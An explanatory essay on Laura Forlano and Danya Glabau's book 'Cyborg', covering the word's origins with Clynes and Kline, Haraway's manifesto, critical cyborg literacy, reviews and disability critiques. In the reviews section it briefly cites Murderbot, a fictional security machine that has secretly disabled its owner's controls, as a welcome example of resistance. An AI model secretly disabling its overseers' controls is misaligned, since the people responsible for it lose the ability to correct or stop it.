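# Cyborg by Laura Forlano and Danya Glabau

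## The book and the history of the cyborg it draws on

*Cyborg*, by Laura Forlano and Danya Glabau, is a short introduction to cyborg theory, a body of writing about people and the machines, drugs and devices they live with. A cyborg, short for "cybernetic organism", is a living being that functions partly through technology joined to it. MIT Press published the book on 6 February 2024 in its Essential Knowledge series of pocket-sized introductions. The seven chapters take up 178 of the paperback's 224 pages, and a glossary, notes and reading lists fill most of the rest. Khobra and Gaur (2024), who reviewed the book for the *Journal of Posthumanism*, say it presents complex debates to nonspecialist readers.

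Forlano studies design and technology and is a professor at Northeastern University. The university's profile, *Laura Forlano*, describes her as "a disabled writer, social scientist and design researcher". She holds a doctorate in communications from Columbia and has worked on driverless cars, smart cities, automated work and wearable medical devices. Glabau is a medical anthropologist with a doctorate in science and technology studies (STS) from Cornell. STS examines how societies and their technologies shape one another. She teaches at New York University's engineering school and wrote an earlier book on food allergy activism in the United States. According to her biography in *Cyborgs for the 21st Century* (2024), Long Now Boston's announcement of a talk by her and Forlano, she has also done research for companies and advised biotech start-ups.

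The chapters are Introduction, Cyborg Labor, Cyborg Bodies, Cyborg Culture, A Manifesto for Cyborgs, Troubling Cyborgs, and Conclusion: Cyborg Futures. Forlano and Glabau write from within feminist cyborg theory, in which scholars since Donna Haraway's essay *A Cyborg Manifesto* (1985, revised 1991) have used the cyborg to question fixed divisions such as those between human and machine or man and woman. They contribute an approach they call critical cyborg literacy, for examining how power, gender, race and disability shape the way people imagine, develop, use and resist technology. The word "cyborg" predates this feminist theory and came from a hospital laboratory where researchers were interested in space flight.

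### Cybernetics and the astronaut

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication through feedback in animals and machines. Kunzru (1997), in *You Are Cyborg*, a *Wired* profile of Haraway, traces the cyborg's ancestry to Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician whose book *Cybernetics* came out in 1948. Feedback means that a system measures the effect of its action and adjusts its next action accordingly. A thermostat set to 20 degrees, for example, turns the heating on when the room is at 18 and off when it reaches 20. Bodies keep their temperature and blood pressure steady in a similar way, which physiologists call homeostasis. Because the same description fits both machines and bodies, it is easy to imagine a single feedback system that includes both.

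Manfred Clynes and Nathan Kline coined the word "cyborg" in *Cyborgs and Space* (1960), an article for the magazine *Astronautics*. Both men worked at Rockland State Hospital in Orangeburg, New York, where Clynes designed physiological instruments and data-processing systems and Kline, a psychiatrist, directed research. They had presented an earlier version in May 1960 at a symposium on the psychology and physiology of space flight, sponsored by the US Air Force's School of Aviation Medicine. That version was titled "Drugs, Space and Cybernetics", and drugs were central to the proposal.

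Clynes and Kline wanted to work out how a human being could live in space, possibly for very long voyages. They thought sealing the traveller inside a capsule of earthly air was a dangerous stopgap, and compared it to a fish taking a little water along in order to live on land: "The bubble all too easily bursts." A sufficiently clever fish, with a good laboratory and training in biochemistry and engineering, would instead build an instrument that let it breathe air. They proposed that people do the same, and alter the body's regulation to fit the new surroundings.

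They defined the cyborg as an "exogenously extended organizational complex functioning as an integrated homeostatic system unconsciously". "Exogenously extended" means that some parts come from outside the organism. "Homeostatic" means that these parts help the body keep its internal conditions stable. They wanted this to happen "unconsciously" because an astronaut who had to keep checking dials to stay alive would, they wrote, become "a slave to the machine". If the added parts worked without the astronaut's attention, the astronaut would be "free to explore, to create, to think, and to feel".

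Clynes and Kline gave an existing example, a 220-gram rat, and printed its photograph with a caption calling it "one of the first Cyborgs". Under its skin was an osmotic pump, a capsule developed by the researcher S. Rose that released a chemical slowly and continuously. Such capsules could deliver as little as 0.01 millilitres a day for 200 days, and doctors had already used the apparatus to give patients heparin, which prevents blood clots. Kunzru calls the Rockland rat the world's first cyborg, which is more than the caption claims. The rat also only partly met the 1960 definition, because a pump on its own doesn't sense or correct anything.

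Clynes and Kline wrote that joining the pump to a sensor and a controller would create a continuous control loop. Their example was blood pressure. A sensor reads the astronaut's systolic pressure, and the controller compares the reading with a reference value chosen for conditions in space. The pump then releases a drug that raises the pressure if the reading is low, or one that widens the blood vessels if it is high. The loop works like a thermostat, with a person in place of the room. They acknowledged that nobody could run such a loop without knowing the right blood pressure for space.

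The rest of the article lists bodily functions and proposals for each. Stimulants would keep the crew awake for weeks. On long flights, cooling would slow the metabolism and save food and oxygen. An "inverse fuel cell" would replace the lungs, splitting carbon dioxide and returning the oxygen to circulation. In *Cyborg-Technology Relations*, a philosophical paper on disabled people and their devices, Earle and Shew (2024) point out that Clynes and Kline had hormones and chemicals in mind more than robotic limbs. One proposal conflicts with the promise of freedom. Because an astronaut in a psychotic episode might refuse medication, Clynes and Kline wanted a companion, or a controller on earth, to be able to trigger the injection remotely.

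### Haraway's essay

Military interest in such projects grew quickly, and by the mid-1960s, Kunzru reports, the Air Force was spending millions of dollars on exoskeletons, robot arms and biofeedback devices. Haraway, who had trained as a biologist at Yale, encountered military technology during her first teaching job. In Laura Flanders & Friends' *Donna Haraway on Cyborgs, “Oddkin” & Resisting the Monoculture of the Mind* (2026), an interview, she recalls that the job was in Honolulu in the early 1970s, when the Vietnam War was turning the Pacific into a theatre of electronic warfare. She did not see giving up technology and returning to nature as the remedy. Her essay began, according to the magazine Logic, as an assignment on feminist strategy for the *Socialist Review* after Ronald Reagan's election.

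Haraway starts with the familiar definition of a cyborg as a hybrid of machine and organism, and adds that it is "a creature of social reality as well as a creature of fiction". She means that medicine and factories already join people to machines, while novels and films give people the images they use to understand that connection. Her argument rests on the claim that three boundaries had broken down by the late twentieth century.

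One boundary is between human and animal. Biologists had found tool use, social behaviour and mental life in animals as well as humans, and Haraway thought that nothing convincing remained to separate the two. Another boundary is between organism and machine. Older machines did not move or design themselves, and people could regard them as crude imitations of life. Computers and automatic systems made this contrast doubtful. Haraway wrote, "Our machines are disturbingly lively, and we ourselves frighteningly inert." Biologists had also begun to describe organisms as systems of coded information.

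The remaining boundary, between the physical and the non-physical, is the least clear. Haraway is thinking of microelectronics, with chips too small to see and signals that seem to weigh nothing. In Overthink's *Closer Look*, a podcast episode on the essay, the philosopher Ellie Anderson gives the example of a phone, which is an object in the hand but also gives access to images and places that are not there. Her co-host David Peña-Guzmán objects that a tiny component is still physical. He is right about the components, but his objection doesn't affect Haraway's main concern in the passage, which is political. Devices that look clean and weightless are hard to see as instruments of power, and they conceal "immense human pain in Detroit and Singapore", where people lose manufacturing jobs or assemble the electronics.

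Haraway calls cyborgs the "illegitimate offspring of militarism and patriarchal capitalism", and of state socialism too, but she adds that illegitimate children are often "exceedingly unfaithful to their origins". Modern war, she writes, depends on command, control, communication and intelligence, which cost 84 billion dollars in the US defence budget for 1984. She calls the wider order the "informatics of domination", in which managers and states treat workers, bodies and populations as information to code, break up and recombine. A long table in the essay sets old terms against new ones, such as reproduction against replication and mind against artificial intelligence. Anderson thinks the table overstates the change, since eugenics and racial hierarchy, both in Haraway's "old" column, persist. That seems a fair criticism of the table, but less fair as a criticism of the claim that a new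 kind of control has arrived.

Haraway's political proposal follows from the same distrust of origins. Feminists had looked for something all women share on which to build a movement. Socialist feminists found it in labour, extending Marx's idea to cover housework and motherhood, while the legal theorist Catharine MacKinnon found it in men's sexual appropriation of women. Haraway argues that being female does not by itself unite women, and that each theory treats one kind of domination as the basis of all the others and adds race only as an afterthought.

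Haraway replaces identity with affinity, which she defines as "related not by blood but by choice". She takes the model from the theorist Chela Sandoval's account of "women of colour" as a political name. Chicana and Black American women had found that "woman" tended to mean white women and "Black" tended to mean Black men. The new name assumed no common essence, and people formed a group around it by deliberate coalition. Haraway's local example is the Livermore Action Group, an anti-nuclear campaign in California that united witches, engineers, Christians and Leninists around a shared aim. She also sees a danger that a movement with no common basis may dissolve into endless difference. Her test is whether differences are merely playful or belong to systems of domination, and she leaves the reader to apply it.

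Haraway holds these parts together with irony. She calls the essay "an ironic political myth", and by irony she means keeping two incompatible things in view because both are true. A cyborg world is, from one side, the final grid of military control over the planet, but from the other it might be a world where people are unafraid of their kinship with animals and machines. She asks her readers to look from both sides at once, since each shows dangers and possibilities that can't be seen from the other. She makes her choice with both in mind in the essay's last line, "I would rather be a cyborg than a goddess". The goddess stands for a feminism that looks for women's freedom in a lost closeness to nature, and Haraway thinks there is no such closeness to return to.

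### What Haraway changed

Haraway's cyborg keeps much of the 1960 idea. Clynes and Kline had already stopped treating the natural body as a fixed limit, and they used a single language of signals and control as a tool for describing both organism and machine. Haraway accepts that such a language exists, but she treats it as having a history and giving some people power over others.

Haraway first widened the category of cyborg to include people without implants. In the hospital version, an astronaut or a laboratory rat becomes a cyborg when an engineer adds a device for a purpose. Haraway writes of everyone in the late twentieth century that "we are cyborgs". She explained the point to Kunzru using running shoes and gym equipment, products of an age in which people think of the body as a high-performance machine.

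Haraway also has a different idea of the human being inside the cyborg. Clynes and Kline rebuild the lungs and circulation so that the explorer can go on thinking and feeling much as before. Haraway doubts that such an inner person exists, complete before being connected to anything else. She sees the self-sufficient hero as the bad end of the Western story, "an ultimate self untied at last from all dependency, a man in space". This describes the astronaut as a cultural hero better than it describes the 1960 article. Clynes and Kline understood very well how dependent a person in space would be, and their devices hid that dependence without ending it.

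Clynes and Kline's text and Haraway's take opposing views of control. A homeostatic loop works when the signal arrives intact and the system returns to its set point without anyone noticing. Haraway wants cyborg politics to be a struggle "against perfect communication", on the side of noise. She also asks for "responsibility" in making boundaries, which requires attention to the arrangements Clynes and Kline hoped to make automatic. Kunzru credits her with turning a Cold War icon into a feminist symbol, but this leaves out half of her irony, because she keeps the Cold War icon as one of her two views of the cyborg.

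Haraway has continued to revise the figure of the cyborg. When asked in 2026 what a new manifesto would contain, she told Laura Flanders & Friends that it would have to deal with the world of OpenAI, algorithms built on mined data, and what she calls "monocultures of the mind", the reduction of thought to purely instrumental thinking.

### Film cyborgs and transhumanism

Most people know the cyborg from the screen. In the 1970s, *The Six Million Dollar Man* and *The Bionic Woman* turned people with artificial parts into popular heroes. Earle and Shew sort the later films into two groups. In *The Terminator* (1984) and *Cyborg* (1989), the cyborg is usually a military-made villain who hides behind a human face, and the horror comes when the skin peels away. In *Ghost in the Shell* (1995) and *Alita: Battle Angel* (2019), the cyborg is the heroine, physically superb and unsure whether she is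 still human. In both groups, the machine part threatens either other people or the character's own humanity. Haraway declares the boundary between human and machine already broken, but these stories still rely on it, because their suspense comes from its violation. Haraway also draws on film, using Rachel, the artificial woman in *Blade Runner*, as an image of the "fear, love, and confusion" of a cyborg culture.

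Transhumanism, the project of enhancing humans by technology, is closer to Clynes and Kline. Earle and Shew's examples include Ray Kurzweil and Martine Rothblatt, who suggest that people might escape death by copying their minds into digital form. Another example is Zoltan Istvan, who would rather give disabled people exoskeletons than repair the infrastructure that shuts them out. His proposal follows the same reasoning as the 1960 article, which recommended adapting man to his environment instead of the reverse. This reasoning is less persuasive in a city, where builders can add ramps, than in orbit, where nobody can supply an atmosphere.

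Haraway shares little with this programme beyond a refusal to worship nature. Its digital mind that needs no body closely resembles the self "untied" from dependency that she criticises. In the 2026 interview she rejects the wish to be "blissed out of the complexities of history" by some technological apocalypse, and treats it as the same mistake as wishing to return to Eden. Critics, notably the disability scholar Alison Kafer, have faulted Haraway for holding up disabled people as model hybrids without asking about their experience.

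### The history in the book

According to its reviewers, *Cyborg* covers each of the main strands. Khobra and Gaur write that Forlano and Glabau follow the difficulties of the term "since its inception" and map its cybernetic, popular and feminist uses. They report that the Introduction presents the cyborg as a sociocultural phenomenon that crosses oppositions such as man and woman or mind and body. This is much closer to Haraway's cyborg than to the medical one. The publisher likewise describes the book as reframing both popular and scholarly talk of cyborgs from the perspective of feminist theory. In the podcast episode *Laura Forlano & Danya Glabau*, Jesse Damiani introduces the authors by contrasting them with Hollywood, and sums up its cyborgs as "Shiny tech with a dash of dystopia". He says cyborg theory is for asking how people build a real technology, whom they build it for, whom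 they leave out, and why.

The book seems to include this history to help explain the present. Its chapters on labour, bodies and culture fill 86 pages and come before the 24-page chapter "A Manifesto for Cyborgs", which shares its title with the first version of Haraway's essay. *Cyborg Theory with Danya Glabau* (2024), a lecture announcement from the Dresher Center for the Humanities, lists the book's contexts as work, medicine and disability, art and design, and feminist theory, but not space flight. In May 2024, Forlano and Glabau presented the book on The Podcast for Social Research (2024), where they gave an overview of the cyborg's history before discussing the human labour hidden behind systems that appear to run by themselves.

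## Critical cyborg literacy and how reviewers received it

The standard short definition of critical cyborg literacy comes from the book's publicity. It emphasizes power dynamics and then covers how "social and cultural factors such as gender, race, and disability" shape the way technology "is imagined, developed, used, and resisted". The Burnes Center for Social Change, where Forlano is a senior fellow, used this definition to announce a talk by Forlano and Glabau in March 2024. They offer the approach to people in engineering, computing, art, design and health care, and to social scientists and humanities scholars.

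### The parts of the definition

Forlano and Glabau divide the life of a technology into four stages, in which people imagine, develop, use and resist it. On an ordinary reading of these verbs, people imagine a technology when they settle on a problem and picture a device that would solve it, and they develop it when they choose its sensors, data, price and default settings. Other people then use it, often in ways the makers did not plan. Some resist it by refusing to buy it, switching it off, altering it or campaigning against it. Companies tend to plan a product only as far as its use, and to regard people who refuse it as potential customers. By giving resistance its own stage, Forlano and Glabau treat refusal as something that has reasons and can be studied.

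Power has a different role in the definition from gender, race and disability. At each stage, an analyst looks for power by asking who gets to decide, who gains and who loses, then checks whether the answers differ by gender, race or disability. The words "such as" leave the list of categories open, and Forlano and Glabau add nationality to it in *Cyborg Literacy for the 21st Century*, an EPIC training session for ethnographers.

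This definition concerns society's influence on technology. The notes to the Brooklyn Institute for Social Research's *The Podcast for Social Research* (2024) describe the reverse, presenting critical cyborg literacy as a lens for examining "the constitutive role technology plays" in how people think, behave, know and interact. In this view, technology helps to make people's habits and knowledge what they are. Readers who know only the publicity definition could miss this half of the idea, without which there would be little reason to call the literacy a cyborg one.

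Khobra and Gaur, citing page 4 of the book, add that Forlano and Glabau want readers to analyse technology "critically and creatively". The emphasis on creativity probably comes from design. According to EPIC, Forlano uses research methods such as collaborative games, speculative videos, prototypes and performances to imagine other ways of living with data and computation.

Forlano and Glabau's "literacy" is closer to a critic's than to the technical skill that "computer literacy" usually means. A critic reads a device as the result of decisions that could have gone differently, and can do so without being skilled at using it. A parent who can install an app, change its privacy settings and read its charts is computer literate, but may never have wondered why the company made the app or for whom.

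Critical cyborg literacy also differs from human-centred design, in which designers start from users' needs. They interview and observe users, build a prototype, test it with them and revise it. A team designing a baby monitor might find that tired parents want reassurance, and so design a gentler alarm. Someone practising critical cyborg literacy would also ask where the need for reassurance came from and who profits from it, and would consider people who don't count as users, such as the workers who assemble the device or the babysitter it records. On EPIC's *emerging technology* page, the blurb for a separate session on working responsibly with new technologies describes existing human-centred approaches as "not adequate". The definition of critical cyborg literacy doesn't require such a strong claim. A designer could use both approaches, interviewing users about their needs and then asking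 how power shapes those needs.

### A baby monitor at each stage

A wearable baby monitor is a convenient example that does not come from the book but is close to Glabau's own research. Her staff profile at NYU Tandon School of Engineering describes a current project on how new parents use advice and how apps and devices shape ideas of what makes a "good" parent. She had already written an essay, "Sins of the Mother", for the magazine *Real Life*. Long Now Boston says it is about the special perils of medical self-tracking for pregnant people and parents.

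A baby monitor might be a sock with a sensor that reads a sleeping baby's pulse and blood oxygen and sends the readings to a phone. If a reading leaves a set range, an alarm sounds and a parent gets up to look. This is nearly Clynes and Kline's control loop, with a parent in place of the pump. They meant the loop to work without the astronaut's attention, but the sock gives the parent a stream of numbers to watch. It's an open question whether the cyborg is the baby, the parent or the two together.

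At the imagining stage, the analyst asks who decided that a sleeping baby needs a sensor. Siibak, in *Digital parenting and the datafied child*, a chapter in an OECD book on education, argues that the technology industry, the popular press and marketing have combined with social expectations of the "responsible parent" to create a norm of "plugged-in parenting". Siibak calls the result "intimate dataveillance", the close monitoring of children through data. If Siibak is right, the sock is marketed to relieve a worry that its own advertising helps to spread. An analyst would look at whether the advertisements show a mother or a father awake at night, and at what kind of home the advertisers assume. The analyst would also consider other ways to help exhausted parents that nobody imagined, such as longer paid leave or visits from a nurse.

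During development, these assumptions become engineering choices. These sensors shine light through the skin, and in hospital patients they have tended to overestimate blood oxygen in people with darker skin. A company that tested its sock mainly on light-skinned babies could therefore unintentionally sell a device that misses low oxygen levels in babies with darker skin. Disability matters to the design of both the alarm and the reference range. An alarm that only makes a noise is useless to a deaf parent, and a baby with a heart condition may be stable at a reading the app treats as an emergency. The company holds most of the power at this stage because it sets the range, keeps the readings and can change the subscription terms after the family has come to depend on the sock.

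Studying the stage of use requires fieldwork. In *Quantified Baby*, Wang, O'Kane and colleagues (2017) studied parents using a baby wearable "in the wild", meaning in ordinary surroundings outside the laboratory. A laboratory test that establishes whether a sensor reads correctly can't show which parent has the app on their phone, who gets up at three in the morning when the sensor sock slips off, or whether a grandparent minding the baby feels helped or watched. Those are the important facts for someone interested in gender and care work, and they may vary between households.

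Resistance can be partial and undramatic. Fortune (2016) reported the case of Melissa Knobloch, a 33-year-old mother in Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, who had downloaded a handful of apps to track her ten-week-old son's meals, sleep and nappy changes. Overwhelmed by the data, she deleted many of the apps but kept a bedside video monitor and a motion detector that warns a parent when a sleeping child has been still for too long. "It's more about peace of mind now," she said. She would still be counted as a user in sales figures, which would not record her refusal. An analyst could also overstate that refusal, because Knobloch objected to the amount of information but gave no sign of objecting to monitoring itself, which her baby had no way to refuse.

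### What the method cannot decide

*Fortune* described the motion detector as a tool for preventing sudden infant death syndrome, the unexplained death of a sleeping baby. Knobloch spoke only of peace of mind. The method is good for exposing this gap between a medical purpose and an emotional one, and for asking who benefits when parents confuse them. But its questions about power cannot establish whether a monitor saves lives, however well or badly the device fares on them. That requires comparing babies who have the device with similar babies who do not. If one baby in 2,500 dies in this way and a monitor halves the risk, a trial would need more than 100,000 babies in each group to detect the difference by the usual statistical standards.

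Even within its intended scope, the method produces questions more than measurements. It would lead an analyst to suspect that the sensor reads less accurately on dark skin, but someone would still have to test the sensor. The method also doesn't rank its findings, so a parent deciding whether to buy the sock still has to judge whether the company's control over the data matters more than a few extra hours of sleep.

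A sceptic could also object that the definition presupposes its main finding, that gender, race and disability shape technology. Anyone who looks for their influence at all four stages will probably find some. This would be a serious problem if Forlano and Glabau offered the definition as a hypothesis to test. It matters less for a guide to where to look, provided analysts are willing to report when a factor made little difference, a result that fieldwork at least allows.

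### Teaching it to working ethnographers

EPIC is a professional body for ethnographers, who study people by observing and talking with them in everyday settings. Many of its members do this work for companies. In the session there, Forlano and Glabau taught participants to apply critical cyborg literacy to ethnographic studies of technology, using examples from current digital products. EPIC presented the literacy as a framework for use in "product or service development projects". Glabau already had a connection with EPIC. Her other contributions listed there include a webinar introducing cyborg anthropology and a review of Virginia Eubanks's *Automating Inequality*, a book about high-tech tools that profile and police poor people.

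The method is hard to apply here. An ethnographer hired by the sock's manufacturer can report that the alarm wakes mothers more than fathers, or that the company should test the sensor on more babies, and the product team can act on both findings. The same ethnographer would find it much harder to report that the company is selling a remedy for a worry it encourages. The method values both kinds of finding equally, but an employer has reason to welcome only the kind that improves the product. Glabau knows these constraints firsthand. According to her biography at Long Now Boston, she has worked as a consultant, designing research frameworks to fit software teams' goals and carrying out six-month studies for clients.

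Glabau has worked on a similar problem with engineering students. Data & Society's *Danya Glabau*, a profile written while the book was in preparation, reports that she and Kadija Ferryman were developing an STS-based way to expand ethics training across NYU's engineering school. Students are freer than employees to conclude that a device should not exist, so the method may suit classrooms better than product teams.

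Forlano and Glabau have also presented the approach to audiences with no professional stake in it. In September 2024 they introduced it at the Cambridge Science Festival, in a talk that Long Now Boston advertised to technologists, artists and the "simply curious". Women in AI Ethics' Reading Circle held an hour-long session on the book under the heading "AI + Feminism".

### Reviews and reader responses

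The publisher's page for Cyborg prints one line of praise, credited to Urgent Futures, which calls the book "an excellent introduction to the subject and a foundational text" for critical cyborg literacy. Urgent Futures is Jesse Damiani's podcast, and the line comes from his introduction to an interview with Forlano and Glabau. It is not an independent review, since Damiani was welcoming his guests, whom he also called "the two perfect people, ahem, cyborgs" to explain the subject. Calling the book "a foundational text" also adds little, because a book that introduces a notion is bound to be foundational for it.

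The book has received little independent response. The main scholarly review is Khobra and Gaur's, which runs to four pages in the December 2024 issue of the *Journal of Posthumanism*. Their abstract is favourable and contains no objections. In it, they present the book's "cyborg-thinking" as a way forward in facing a shared technological present. They treat critical cyborg literacy as a distinct approach but don't compare it in the abstract with other critical methods in STS. Both work on literature and new media at the Indian Institute of Technology Roorkee, and Khobra's doctoral research is on posthuman themes in Indian speculative fiction. They are therefore better placed to judge the book's account of the theory than how it reads to newcomers.

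A three-star review by shanaqui on the book-tracking site StoryGraph is better evidence on that point. It describes a down-to-earth book about low-paid workers who have to work alongside machines or risk losing their jobs to them, and about disabled people who rely on technology that could suddenly stop working. Shanaqui found the book interesting, "slim though it is".

In part of the review, shanaqui criticises the book's use of fiction. The only fictional cyborg shanaqui reports finding is Seven of Nine, the woman in *Star Trek: Voyager* whom a collective of machine-enhanced drones absorbed as a child, and Forlano and Glabau more or less dismiss her as unhelpful for cyborg theory. The series ended in 2001, more than twenty years before the book appeared. Instead, shanaqui suggests Ann Leckie's Breq, a starship's artificial mind surviving in a single human body, and Martha Wells's Murderbot,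 a part-organic security machine that a company rents out to clients. Forlano and Glabau may simply not follow recent science fiction, as shanaqui acknowledges. Still, the omission seems a bigger missed opportunity than shanaqui suggests, because Murderbot, which has secretly disabled its owner's controls, would have suited a book with a chapter on cyborg labour and a method that includes a stage for resistance.

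The other complaint is about language. shanaqui calls the book an accessible introduction, but says some of its wording resembles very academic literary theory, which makes it "a tad less accessible". This matters because the book was intended, according to Data & Society, for "scholarly, technical, and non-scholarly audiences". shanaqui is only one reader, and admits to disliking literary theory, but also has a master's degree. Readers without one are unlikely to find the wording easier.

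The book's publicity lends the complaint some support. The Burnes Center for Social Change invited the public to hear about technology as "situated, political, and embodied", meaning that particular people make it in particular places, it affects who has power, and people live with it through their bodies. The Brooklyn Institute for Social Research promised a discussion of the cyborg "beyond its technicity", meaning beyond its technical side. The book's core definition, with its four everyday verbs, is much easier to follow than this publicity. Forlano and Glabau also provide a glossary of about four pages and a list of further reading. A glossary can explain a word such as "embodied", but it helps less when a reader finds the style of whole sentences difficult. Listeners' opinions on the style might have been useful, but the audiobook's Canadian Audible page had no comments.

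## Disability, gender, race and the claim that everyone is a cyborg

Forlano and Glabau address almost anyone who works or lives with technology. By a familiar argument, all of these people are already cyborgs, because a cyborg is a person whose life is coupled with technology and nearly everyone's life now is. The conclusion follows from the premises, and few people in a country with piped water and mobile phones would deny that they live with technology. If the argument has a fault, it is in the definition, because "coupled" can mean anything from owning a phone to relying on a machine to correct one's heartbeat.

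According to the publisher's description, Forlano and Glabau examine "whether modern technologies make us all cyborgs", which leaves the answer open. The description gives three reasons to think they do: people use technologies every day at work, carry them inside their bodies for medical reasons, and explore new possibilities with them as artists or activists. These reasons don't all support the same conclusion, because an office worker is much less closely tied to a laptop than a heart patient is to a pacemaker. The Brooklyn Institute for Social Research also posed the idea as a question when it announced its podcast with Forlano and Glabau. The hosts of another podcast stated it outright, titling their episode with the pair *We Are All Cyborgs*. Glabau has at least entertained the idea, as the announcement of her Nerd Nite talk, *Cyborg Feminism and the Future of Technology*, includes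 the question "what if we have always been cyborg?"

The book's table of contents suggests that Forlano and Glabau qualify the claim that everyone is a cyborg. One section is called "Cripborgs and Tryborgs", and both words come from disabled writers. "Cripborg" uses "crip", a slur that disabled activists have reclaimed, and appears in the title of an article by Mallory Kay Nelson, Ashley Shew and Bethany Stevens. "Tryborg" is the poet Jillian Weise's name for non-disabled people who claim to be cyborgs. Forlano and Glabau may not endorse that insult, but they evidently include the views of people who reject the universal claim. One of the ten statements that make up their conclusion, "Cyborgs Are Situated", also suggests that they care about differences between cyborgs.

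### Testing the definition on five devices

Three possible meanings of "coupled" give different results for the same five devices.

| Device | Regulates the body by feedback | Sends or receives data | If it stops working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | No | No | Blurred sight, trivial for some people and serious for others |
| Smartphone | No | Yes | Usually inconvenience |
| Basic prosthetic leg | No | No | The wearer needs crutches or a wheelchair |
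| Implanted defibrillator | Yes | Often, to a clinic | Nothing corrects a dangerous heart rhythm |
| Networked insulin pump with glucose sensor | Yes | Yes | Serious illness can follow within hours |

Clynes and Kline originally required feedback that keeps the body stable, and only the defibrillator and the pump meet that requirement. If the test is based on data, the smartphone also counts. If the test is whether losing the device would be a serious loss, most phones don't count, but the prosthetic leg does, and so do some people's glasses. Everyone is a cyborg only under a definition loose enough to ignore these differences.

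In *Data Rituals in Intimate Infrastructures*, Forlano (2017) describes living with type 1 diabetes, in which the body stops making insulin. She wears a pump and a monitor that reads her glucose through a sensor under the skin. She distinguishes this from wearing eyeglasses, a prosthetic leg or a hearing aid because it makes her "a networked hybrid", sending and receiving data wirelessly, though she expects someone to object that it is no different. She can't go more than an hour unplugged or move more than twenty feet from the receiver. If she spends too long brushing her teeth in the bathroom, the monitor loses her signal, and she waits fifteen minutes for it to return.

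A network connection isn't enough to make someone a cyborg, since that test would include every smartphone owner and exclude most people with artificial legs. Forlano's account adds the missing criterion, which is that she depends on the connection hour by hour. It also shows why a list of devices can't settle who counts, since one person may medically depend on a device that another person doesn't. Her glucose app ran on an ordinary iPhone, and when the app began crashing every few minutes, a phone fault became a medical problem.

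Earle and Shew define a cyborg as someone who has inside the body, or fundamentally relies on, a technology without which important bodily functions would be impossible. They count wheelchairs, ostomy bags, joint replacements, and medication for conditions such as depression and ADHD, so their "narrower" category still includes many millions of people. They also say that a cyborg remains one when the device is off. A person who has put the wheelchair aside for the night still plans around it and feels its absence.

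Glasses are a difficult case for this view. In *Cyborg Maintenance* (2026), Joshua Earle grants that a broken pair of glasses and a loose wheelchair wheel may be similarly annoying and take similar effort to fix. But he argues that in many more cases the difference is one of kind, because most people do not fear for their safety when they take their glasses off at night. That is true of most people, but someone who can't cross a road without glasses seems to meet the definition he wrote with Shew. Earle and Shew partly admit this when they describe one of themselves as a non-cyborg who "doesn't even wear glasses".

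### Choosing to be a cyborg

The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles saw the trouble with loose definitions of "cyborg" early. *Engineering Cyborg Ideology* (Hayles, 1995) reviewed Diane Greco's electronic hypertext *Cyborg*, which describes "cyborg" as an identity that a person chooses on her own. Hayles thought of her friend Vivian Sobchack, who had an artificial limb and lectured about herself as a cyborg. People in Sobchack's position can generally choose only between an artificial limb and no limb.

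Greco could reply that she used "cyborg" metaphorically, for anyone wired into electronic circuits. Hayles answers that other parts of Greco's argument then fail, because they rely on the cyborg's body being deliberately designed through technology, which is true only of literal cyborgs. The argument that everyone is a cyborg is open to the same objection. Readers can easily accept its definition of a cyborg as a person who uses technology, but its conclusion sounds important because they still picture someone with a machine in the body.

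Weise thinks the word "cyborg" belongs to disabled people. In *As a cyborg, I seek a disabled reality*, a letter to a fellow poet, Weise writes, "To be a cyborg, one has to be disabled." Weise counts nearly anyone with metal in or attached to the body, including people with canes and ventilators, as well as people on drugs that "jostle our brains". The model Lila Moss, who wore an insulin pump to the Met Gala, qualifies. For more than a decade Weise had been telling people that cyborgs exist outside science fiction, and they kept treating it as a joke or a phase. With "tryborg", Weise switched from defending the word "cyborg" to attacking people who use it without living as cyborgs.

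In *The Dawn of the Tryborg*, a 2016 *New York Times* essay, Weise calls Haraway a tryborg because she is not disabled, has no interface and uses the cyborg as a metaphor. Weise compares this to one group speaking for another as though the other did not exist. The comparison is strongest where a metaphor displaces the people it describes. A theorist who writes "we are cyborgs" does not take on the terms that, in Weise's account, others set for disabled people when they call their limbs "fake" and make parts of their bodies subject to warranties.

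Weise's history is weaker than this political point. Weise traces disabled cyborgs back to Hephaestus, the lame Greek god of metalworking, but the men who coined the word had a healthy astronaut in mind. The criteria also don't quite agree, since a footballer with a steel pin in a healed ankle has metal in the body but no disability. Forlano's short essay *CybORGs* (2025) summarizes Weise's view as being that disabled people are the only real cyborgs and "everyone else is a tryborg". Weise more carefully describes a tryborg as someone trying to get into the identity, so a person who owns a phone but doesn't claim that it makes them a cyborg is neither a cyborg nor a tryborg.

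Alison Kafer makes a different objection in *Feminist, Queer, Crip* (2013), arguing that Haraway shows little interest in how disabled people live and presents disability as "a single, universal experience". Kafer does not want to reserve the cyborg for people with devices. Haraway counts Asian factory workers as cyborgs because of their place in global capitalism, where multinational companies can cut wages and safety costs, but she gives no such account of disabled people's circumstances. Kafer finds that disabled people appear either in futuristic fiction or in a monstrous past, never in the present. She also thinks Haraway borrows the factory workers as figures without giving enough context.

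Kafer's remedy, quoted in Society and Space, is to understand disabled people as cyborgs "not because of our bodies" but "because of our political practices". This would rule out the argument that everyone is a cyborg, since coupling with technology would no longer make anyone one. It would also exclude some of Weise's cyborgs, such as a man with a pacemaker who has never thought of himself as disabled or joined others in demanding anything. Weise's definition is better for recognising people whom others overlook, and Kafer's is better for explaining what they might do together.

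### Where disability lies

These disputes rest on two models of disability. In the medical model, disability lies in the body and is remedied by a treatment or device, while in the social model it lies in arrangements that exclude people whose bodies differ. A story from the ethnographer Cassandra Hartblay's entry on the cyborg for the series *Keywords for Ethnography and Design* illustrates the difference. During fieldwork in the Russian city of Petrozavodsk in 2012, she asked people to photograph badly built access ramps for a blog. After two months, almost nobody had. A man with a mobility impairment explained that he couldn't get over the steps out of his own building, and that if someone was going to take him out, it had better be for something more interesting. The medical model locates his disability in his legs, but in the social model the steps disabled him, and a builder could have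 removed the disability by changing them.

Type 1 diabetes fits the social model less well, because changing buildings or laws doesn't remove the need for insulin. Society still decides the price of insulin and who has insurance. Forlano notes that disability studies has paid diabetes little attention and that many diabetics themselves reject the association with disability. She accepts the association and calls herself a "disabled cyborg". In *CybORGs* she explains that the term covers both herself and her pump and sensor system, since "technologies will continue to fail because they are social". In other words, the devices fail because the people who make and maintain them have limits.

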